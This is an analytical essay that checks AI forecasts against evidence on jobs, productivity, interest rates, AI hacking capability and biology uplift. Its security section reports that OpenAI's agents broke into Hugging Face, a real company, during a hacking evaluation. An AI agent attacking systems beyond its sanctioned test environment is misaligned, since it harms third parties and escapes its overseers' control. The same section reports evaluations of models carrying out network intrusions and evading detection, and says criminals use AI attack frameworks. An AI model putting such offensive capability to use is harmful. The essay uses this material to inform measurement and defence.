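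The labor force participation rate in February 2026 was closer to the rapid path than the slow one, but this is weak evidence of rapid disruption. Straight lines from January 2025 put the rate that month at about 62.4% on the slow path and 61.9% on the rapid one, and the actual rate was 62.0%. That is less than two standard errors from the slow path. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its population estimates every January, which can move the rate without anyone leaving work.

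Participation is also a much better test of AI's effects than of its progress. The economists' forecasts within each scenario were so spread out that, if we treat them as bell curves, a rate of 59.3% in 2030 would be about as likely without rapid AI progress as with it. GDP is only slightly more informative about progress. Five years of 4% growth would be about 1.4 times as likely with rapid progress as without it, which would raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 18%.

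One quarter of growth is far weaker evidence. *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, cites official figures of 3.4% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. That matches the rapid scenario, but much of the current boom comes from companies building data centres because of what they expect from AI. A new data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it makes anyone more productive.

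### Young workers and everyone else

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the payroll firm ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly records of individual workers to compare employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in other occupations, before and after ChatGPT. It controls for shocks that hit whole firms, so company-wide cuts would not produce the result. By September 2025, workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations had seen a 16% relative decline in employment, while older workers had not. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

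Using data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment of young workers had fallen by 11% in occupations exposed to AI and risen by 10% in less exposed ones, a gap of 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so a boom in hiring young nurses, for example, would widen it even if no young programmer lost work.

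The Budget Lab at Yale has found little change across the whole labour market. It examines whether workers are moving between occupations unusually fast, assuming that large-scale automation would shrink the share in the most exposed jobs. Brookings reported that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the lab repeated its analysis on 14 October 2026 and again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

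Both results can be true because young workers in exposed jobs are a small group. If they make up 2.5% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them amounts to less than 0.5% of total employment, which is easy to miss in a labour market where millions of people change jobs every month.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the Stanford result. It uses the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate still had not risen significantly in 2026.

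A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and would then count as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports this explanation. It finds that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu's method may also miss small effects. If each summer's survey included 1,500 recent graduates in the labour force and about 8% were unemployed, the rate would have to change by about two percentage points between summers to be distinguishable from chance.

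Layoff announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, though they attract more attention than any of these studies. Employers cited AI for 116,175 planned US job cuts from January to August 2026, about 22% of all announced cuts, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. But US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and a company cutting costs may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI.

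### Rival explanations

If AI caused the trouble for young workers, it should have started after firms had useful AI. A working paper described in a Russian news report, *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), combines US unemployment-insurance records with online career histories. It finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, and that graduates from 2021 onwards were already less likely to enter those occupations. AI can't explain the start of the decline, though it might explain why the gap kept widening after other causes had faded.

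The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 may explain the early decline, because technology companies depend on cheap borrowing. Fortune reports that economists at Google gave this explanation for the Stanford result. Controlling for shocks to whole firms answers part of the objection. But hiring freezes made to save money hurt beginners most, and if firms with many jobs exposed to AI relied more on freezes, the result would still look like an effect of AI.

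Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline. Most jobs that AI can do are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. Beginners who work from home are harder to train, and an employer who no longer needs anyone in the office can hire abroad. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed those occupations from their data, they still found a decline among young workers in the remaining exposed jobs. Remote work may have added to the decline, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

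Unemployment in Sweden has risen sharply in the occupations most exposed to AI, but AI may not be the main cause. Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* presents a trade-union analysis of 369 occupations from November 2022 to July 2026. Registered unemployment rose by 10% in moderately exposed white-collar occupations and by 47% in the most exposed quarter. In the second most exposed quarter, it rose by 41% among white-collar workers but hardly changed among blue-collar workers. If exposure to AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen in both groups. Sweden also had an economic downturn in those years, and the union's analysts don't claim that AI caused the rise.

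The most direct check is whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring beginners. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found similar early-career declines in Denmark, but no strong link to whether a worker's firm used generative AI. This is the best evidence against AI as the main cause. However, Danish firms may differ from American ones, and a firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later.

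### Why measures of exposure disagree

All these comparisons depend on a list of exposed occupations, and researchers build that list in different ways. Suppose AI could do 60% of an accountant's tasks, accountants use it for 10%, and in most of those cases it helps them instead of doing the task alone. Accounting is then highly exposed if researchers count what AI could do, slightly exposed if they count what accountants use it for, and barely exposed if they count only the tasks it does alone.

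Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) measures what AI could do or help with. It scores 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 and places financial managers (3.20) above proofreaders (2.36), though few people would expect managers to lose their jobs first. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines what AI could do with records of real use and gives more weight to automation. This comes closer to measuring displacement, but the results depend on who uses one company's product. Dominski and Lee (2025) asked AI models to rate each task, so their scores change as the models improve.

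These choices can reverse a result. Dominski and Lee found that employment in reasoning-heavy jobs fell as exposure rose. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that more exposed occupations grew faster between 2005 and 2023. Pew Research Center also found that more exposed occupations grew faster, but only for men, whose employment grew by 6.3% for each extra point of exposure.

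Much of the contradiction comes from the different periods the studies cover. Pew compares 2017–19 with 2023–26, so its figures include the boom in technology hiring after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure from late 2022, near the end of that boom. If a software industry grew by 30% during the boom and then shrank by 10%, Pew's method would show growth and theirs would show decline.

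Wage studies have the same problem. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and found that real wage growth slowed by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations, with no effect on employment. But Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) points out that only 11 of their 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so one or two unusual occupations could produce the result. By contrast, Business Today reports that the job site Indeed found a 5.7% premium in advertised pay for exposed jobs. The premium shrinks to 2.4% after adjusting for the growing share of senior posts. This fits a market where firms still want experienced people but hire fewer beginners.

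In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) gave researchers an official classification of AI exposure. If they all reported results using both this classification and their own lists, readers could see which disagreements come from the data and which from the definitions.

### More code, little more software

AI has to make firms more productive before it can raise growth, which takes more than access to a chatbot. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks today. But he told the Harvard Gazette (*Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*, 2026) that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because firms feed the systems faulty data and don't train their staff. He thinks this is temporary and expects cheaper, more specialised agents to speed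 up adoption.

In software, a large gain in one task can lead to much smaller gains in what reaches customers. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding is only part of an engineer's job, as Narayanan pointed out, and users have limited time for new programs.

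Forecasts of productivity often ignore such limits. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which professionals did consulting, data and management tasks with AI models of different ages. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8%. The paper projects this forward and multiplies three numbers:

0.199 (share of tasks exposed to AI) × 1.751 (gain on those tasks) × 0.57 (labour's share of costs) ≈ 0.20

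This estimate is a 20% rise in productivity over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. It assumes that firms use AI for every exposed task and that the time saved turns into output. If firms used AI for only a quarter of those tasks, the gain would be 5%. The estimate differs from Acemoglu's mostly because of such assumptions about use, since he considers many of the exposed tasks too hard to automate reliably, or worth little.

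This makes the forecast of hours worked with AI one of the more useful in the survey by Karger and colleagues. In the economists' rapid scenario, the share of working hours assisted by generative AI grows sevenfold from 2024 to 2030, while in the slow scenario it little more than doubles. At constant growth rates, the share would reach about 9% in 2027 in the rapid scenario and 5% in the slow one. A well-designed survey of a few thousand workers could detect that difference years before participation data could distinguish the scenarios. But this would test only adoption, since an hour spent with AI can produce nothing of value.

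### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked what economic data should look like if computers were about to push growth ever higher. His answer depends on whether capital, including computers and software, can easily replace labour. Output grows roughly as follows:

growth of output = capital's share of income × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + productivity growth

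If capital grows by 10% a year, labour grows by 0.5% and productivity stays constant, output grows by 4.3% when capital earns 40% of income and by about 9% when it earns 90%. In the second case, the extra output pays for still more capital. If machines easily replace people, capital's share rises as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. If they don't, the work that still needs people limits output growth, and labour keeps its share.

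Nordhaus checked, among other things, whether capital's share of income was rising, whether productivity growth was speeding up, and whether computers and software made up a growing part of all capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that runaway growth was not near.

His data end before generative AI, and the result of at least one of the tests looks different now. Black Enterprise reports that labour's share of US business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect a fall if an acceleration were approaching, but labour's share has been drifting down since about 2000, and other causes, such as the growing market power of large companies, could explain it. The pace matters too, because at half a point a year, capital's share would take 86 years to rise from 47% to 90%.

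People who expect rapid disruption can reply that they predict a sudden change, while the tests are suited to detecting a gradual one. Past data show how well earlier machines replaced workers. If AI systems learn to do the tasks that still need people, replacing labour could become easy within a few years, with no long trend beforehand. This is a fair objection to using the tests as reassurance. If change came that suddenly, Nordhaus's tests would give little warning, because capital's share would start to climb quickly only once firms were replacing workers on a large scale.

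### Do interest rates show that investors expect it?

Investors have money at stake, and they don't have to wait for official statistics. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if markets expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Halperin is also one of the economists who worked with Karger. The argument uses a standard formula:

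real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and 1 is a common choice. Someone who expects to be five times as rich in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so interest rates must be high to attract savings. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save either, so that fear should also push rates up. Long-term rates were low in 2023, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect AI to bring either outcome within about 30 years.

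The test can detect expectations of explosive growth, but not the smaller changes forecast in the survey. With γ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2.0% to 3.3% would raise real rates by 1.3 percentage points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could hide. The effect on rates also depends on how likely investors think explosive growth is. If growth stays at 2% for four years and then either continues at that rate or jumps to 30%, and impatience is ignored, the interest rate on a ten-year bond would be as follows.

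| Investors' probability of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 7.2% |

The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds never reached 5% between 1997, when they were first sold, and 2025. So investors as a group can't have thought explosive growth as likely as not. But they could have given it a one-in-ten chance without anyone being able to tell, because that would imply an ordinary yield of 2.9%.

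The test is open to doubt for other reasons too. The formula assumes that the person who saves also shares in the growth, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs would save more, which pushes rates down. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can profit by borrowing cheaply for decades, but few people can borrow on that scale, and the bet pays off only after AI has made everyone rich or killed everyone. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US bond yields tended to fall in the weeks around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple formula, this would mean that the releases made investors expect lower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. It seems at least as plausible that the formula leaves out something important.

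High share prices for AI companies are consistent with low interest rates, because investors can expect those companies to earn large profits in an economy that grows by 2.5% a year. Even if market prices do show that investors don't expect rapid disruption, those prices reflect only what investors know, and most of the evidence on AI research inside companies is not public.

### The data that would settle it soonest

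Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on jobs so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. Forecasters who expect rapid disruption and those who don't both predicted a mostly normal labour market in late 2026, so the current calm is little evidence for either view.

Payroll records for young programmers could soon provide a clearer test of *AI 2027*, in which hiring of new programmers nearly stops by July 2027. The 22-to-25 age group spans four years, so if nobody joined it, about a quarter of its workers would age out each year, or roughly 2% a month. By comparison, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure for all exposed jobs grew by three points in the nine months to June 2026, about 0.3 points a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its payroll dashboard monthly,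 so three or four months of data after July 2027 should be enough to tell a hiring stop from a continuation of the present trend.

Payroll records can't show what happens to people after they lose a job. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks unemployment insurance claims in California, where many AI companies are based. Claims data are available quickly and cover almost every employer, but graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. A rise in claims among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI would be new information, since the payroll data show no harm to that group so far.

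The cause can't be identified from either source. To find it, American researchers would need to repeat the Danish study by matching payroll records to each firm's spending on AI, then comparing junior hiring at early adopters and at similar firms that didn't adopt early. Payroll companies and AI companies already hold these records, and a statistical agency could join them without publishing any firm's name. If early adopters had cut junior hiring no more than the others, interest rates or remote work would be the likelier cause, and it would be a mistake to extend the 19% gap into a forecast of mass unemployment.

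## Are security threats growing as fast as forecast?

Attackers avoid most of the delays that slow companies' use of AI, so AI could make attacks worse well before it changes employment. People often confuse three kinds of evidence about this threat: tests of what an AI system can do under controlled conditions, uplift trials that measure how much better people do with the system than without it, and records of what attackers have stolen or disrupted. A system can pass a hard test and still be of little use to a criminal who lacks some other skill, and even a criminal who gets plenty of help from AI can fail because somebody notices the attack.

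Researchers mostly check security forecasts against tests of AI models, because they can easily rerun a test on every new model. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do harmful tasks require volunteers and months of work. Actual harm is the strongest evidence, but it is hard to measure because attackers hide and victims often keep quiet. A government that waits for a disaster before acting will also be too late to prevent it.

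In tests, AI has improved faster than forecasters expected at both hacking and biology. The only large trial of how much AI helps people with biology found much less success than forecasters had predicted, though it used models from mid-2025. AI-assisted hacking is now doing visible harm, but nobody has published a consistent count of it.

### Hacking ability in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. It uses the results to estimate a time horizon, much as METR does for software. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on such tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

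In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Anyone who had planned around the earlier estimates would have expected much slower progress than actually occurred. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would have reached eight hours in December 2028 at the first rate or August 2027 at the second. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

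Six tasks are a small sample, though. A model that could do only 61% of comparable tasks would still have a 5% chance of doing all six (0.61⁶). AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. The trend looks fairly solid, since leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

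AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions could easily differ by that much. But the later version was also the first model to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

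Neither network had any defences, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has strict login controls and automatic protection on its computers, and its designers did not deliberately include a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results AISI announced on 1 December.

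| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Further tests on the Zero Energy network can't provide much more evidence either way, because the best models already solve it every time and can improve only in speed and cost. AISI also has no measurements from between the point when no model had solved the network and the point when the best models always did.

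### What the simulated network leaves out

Several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Most important, although automatic protection was running, no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.

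This omission matters because the newest models have improved least at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. An attack that had to get past five independent checks, with a 52% chance at each, would succeed about 4% of the time. An attacker who tried 100 networks defended this way would still have a 98% chance of getting into at least one, so a good defence protects a particular organisation much better than it protects a whole country.

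Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but AISI describes the network that Astra broke into as hardened, so the two evidently mean different levels of defence. OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold also depends on the word "hardened". A forecast that models will defeat hardened systems by some date therefore needs to list the defences those systems would have.

Other features of the test made the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security notes that a larger budget, better software around the model, or a person steering it could all improve the results. AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

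Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. His reason, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, was that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His judgement is sensible, but "some share" could mean 1% or 40%, and how much a government should spend on the threat depends on which it is.

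### From tests to real attacks

Hacking ability can carry over from tests to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with its own defences, during a hacking evaluation. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, so the break-in did not require Astra's level of hacking ability. This single case gives no success rate, because nobody measured how often such agents fail against other companies.

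Criminals now use AI agents in cyberattacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program, released in July for authorised security testing, that lets language models run most of an attack. Attackers have used it since at least August. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

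The FBI found that attackers mostly ran the program on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The harm so far therefore comes largely from models weaker than those whose test results make headlines, and a forecast of harm has to allow for the time before criminals get comparable models without safeguards. AISI has measured that delay for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on AISI's hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

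Governments have reported a series of attacks in which AI played some part. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert on agent-driven attack tools, says the US cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) covers a breach of Canada's export permit system, an attack that forced some British welfare services offline, and another on the European Commission.

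These reports establish that AI-assisted attacks happen, but not how fast they are growing. "Numerous" doesn't give a count, and there is no earlier count for comparison. Some cases may not belong in a count of AI-assisted attacks. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists the Canadian breach alongside an attack on Czech government services for which it reports no AI involvement. Victims also have a reason to blame AI, since it is less embarrassing than admitting that attackers used an old flaw they had failed to fix.

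Even the figures for a single attack can mislead. The FBI wrote that one campaign "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure counts customers whose accounts the attackers tried to sign in to, not confirmed breaches. Amazon used decoy systems to record attacking agents but couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

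The evidence on hacking lacks a measure of uplift. CISA says the new tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. The FBI adds that people with little technical skill can now run complex attacks. Both claims are plausible, but neither agency estimates how many of the attacks would have happened without the tools, and AISI did not measure how much Astra would help a human hacker.

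### Whether defenders are keeping up

More capable attackers do more harm only if defenders don't improve as fast. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new abilities partly by how they change the balance between attack and defence, and for a newly discovered flaw that balance comes down to time:

days exposed = days until repair − days until attackers exploit the flaw

Suppose attackers used to need 10 days and defenders 20, so a typical organisation was exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 19 days. If defenders then cut their own time to five days, exposure falls to four days, less than before AI. The same improvement in hacking could therefore come with either more harm or less.

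Haigh recommends that organisations deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, but that doesn't show how quickly they do so. In recent incidents, Canada restored its export-permit system three days after discovering the breach, and the European Commission had restored most of its applications four weeks after first detecting the attack. Both times start when the intrusion was noticed, so they leave out how long the weakness had existed before then.

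AI also helps defenders find flaws. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read a program's source code, according to The Decoder. Companies can always read their own code and outside attackers often can't, which is one reason to expect AI to help defenders more. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to repair it, check that nothing else breaks, and install the new version on every machine.

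### Biology in the laboratory

Public evidence on uplift is better in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

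The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have had an effect that the trial couldn't detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial could detect only a very large difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

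Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. These results make some uplift more likely than none, but they come from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had succeeded.

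The models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but they didn't help novices as much as those scores suggested. One reason is that experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn hands-on work better by watching it.

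For written plans, however, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, compared with the internet alone, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The two findings are compatible because a person with a good protocol can still contaminate the cells.

The trial can't show what a determined group could do today. The volunteers used models that are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which made the trial easier than real life in that respect.

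### What the biological forecasts got wrong

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
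| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial therefore refutes the typical forecast of how many novices would succeed, but not the forecast that AI would roughly double their chances, because an uplift of 2.25 lies within the trial's wide margin of error. Which group forecast best depends on whether we judge the success rates or the uplift. Virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but the uplift implied by their medians was almost the same as the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the three core tasks after pooling the data.

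In an earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would reach certain abilities and what would follow. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments.

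Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast.

Parry and colleagues surveyed experts after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, well below the earlier panel's 1.5% a year, even though it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels contained different people. The experts who gave 1.5% may have assumed that an AI system able to pass the test would also help greatly in the laboratory, which the trial did not find. After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median to 0.2%.

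Waiting for an epidemic wouldn't show which figure was right. Five years without one would hardly favour the lower estimate, because the probability of that is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 92.7% if it is 1.5%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

The risk also depends on what governments and companies do. The experts put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards hard to evade, and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

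### What would settle each forecast

For biology, the most useful step would be to repeat the trial with current models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They also said that if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

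A trial of the same size could detect a fivefold gap like that. But researchers would need about 1,000 volunteers in each group to distinguish a success rate of 7% from one of 11%. They could use fewer volunteers if the main outcome were progress through the individual steps, because most volunteers complete some steps even if they never finish. Researchers should also give some volunteers much more practice with AI than the four hours of training in 2025, since a serious attacker would practise.

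The same design would work for hacking and would cost less. Researchers could ask people with modest skills to attack a simulated network, choose at random who gets an AI model, and compare how far each group gets. A third group in which the AI works alone would show whether the human adds anything.

To track actual attacks, governments need a count whose definition stays the same. The count could include intrusions in which investigators have confirmed that the attacker gained control of an account or computer and that an AI system chose several steps in a row without instructions. Governments would count attempts separately. The reports should come from a fixed group of organisations, because otherwise the count would rise whenever more victims reported attacks or more investigators looked for AI.

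The organisations would also have to report intrusions that didn't involve AI. If AI-driven intrusions rose from 5 to 40 a quarter while the total stayed at 100, attackers would mostly be switching to AI. If the total rose to 140, AI would probably be causing additional intrusions. With counts of this size, a year of data could show a doubling but not a rise of a few per cent.

Measuring defence would fill the largest gap. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, and it could run each model on the same network with and without them. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on an undefended network and one time in ten against a competent security team, that would give a first estimate of Haigh's "some share". The same fixed group of organisations could report how long they take to detect intrusions and repair serious flaws, with hospitals and local governments listed separately from technology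 companies.

Governments would need to collect these figures before the release of the open-weight models that Haigh expects in 2027. An open model that solved Zero Energy would confirm his forecast about ability, but governments would need earlier intrusion counts and repair times to find out whether it also led to more successful attacks.

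## Which mistake costs more, acting too early or too late?

Governments may have to respond to a forecast before anyone has collected these figures. They then risk either a false alarm or a miss, and it makes sense to accept more of whichever mistake does less harm. To compare the two, a government has to estimate what a precaution costs, how much harm it prevents, and how much less it would prevent if taken later.

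### When is a forecast probable enough to act on?

Suppose a forecast of disruption has a probability p of being right. If the disruption comes and nobody has prepared, the loss is L. A precaution costs C and averts a share e of that loss. The expected costs are:

acting = C + p(1 − e)L

doing nothing = pL

Acting is cheaper when C is less than peL, which means:

p > C / (eL)

As an invented example, suppose the disruption would cause a loss (L) of 100, acting early would cost (C) 10, and acting would prevent 60% of the loss (e). Acting is worthwhile if the probability of disruption (p) is above 10 / (0.6 × 100), or about 17%. If p is 20%, acting has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 18, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The government should act, even though the alarm will be false four times out of five. A single false alarm is therefore poor evidence that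 officials decided badly.

The margin is narrow, though. If the precaution cost 13 instead of 10, or averted 45% of the loss instead of 60%, doing nothing would be cheaper. In the formula, e matters as much as p, but most public argument about AI forecasts is about p, and for many precautions nobody has tried to measure e.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

The government could also wait six months for better evidence. Suppose a test will then be available that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the forecast is true. With less time left to prepare, the same precaution would avert only 30% of the loss. The government acts only if the test gives a warning.

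| Forecast | Test result | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Warning | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 | 12.8 |
| Right | All-clear | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 100 | 4.0 |
| Wrong | Warning | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | All-clear | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0 | 0 |

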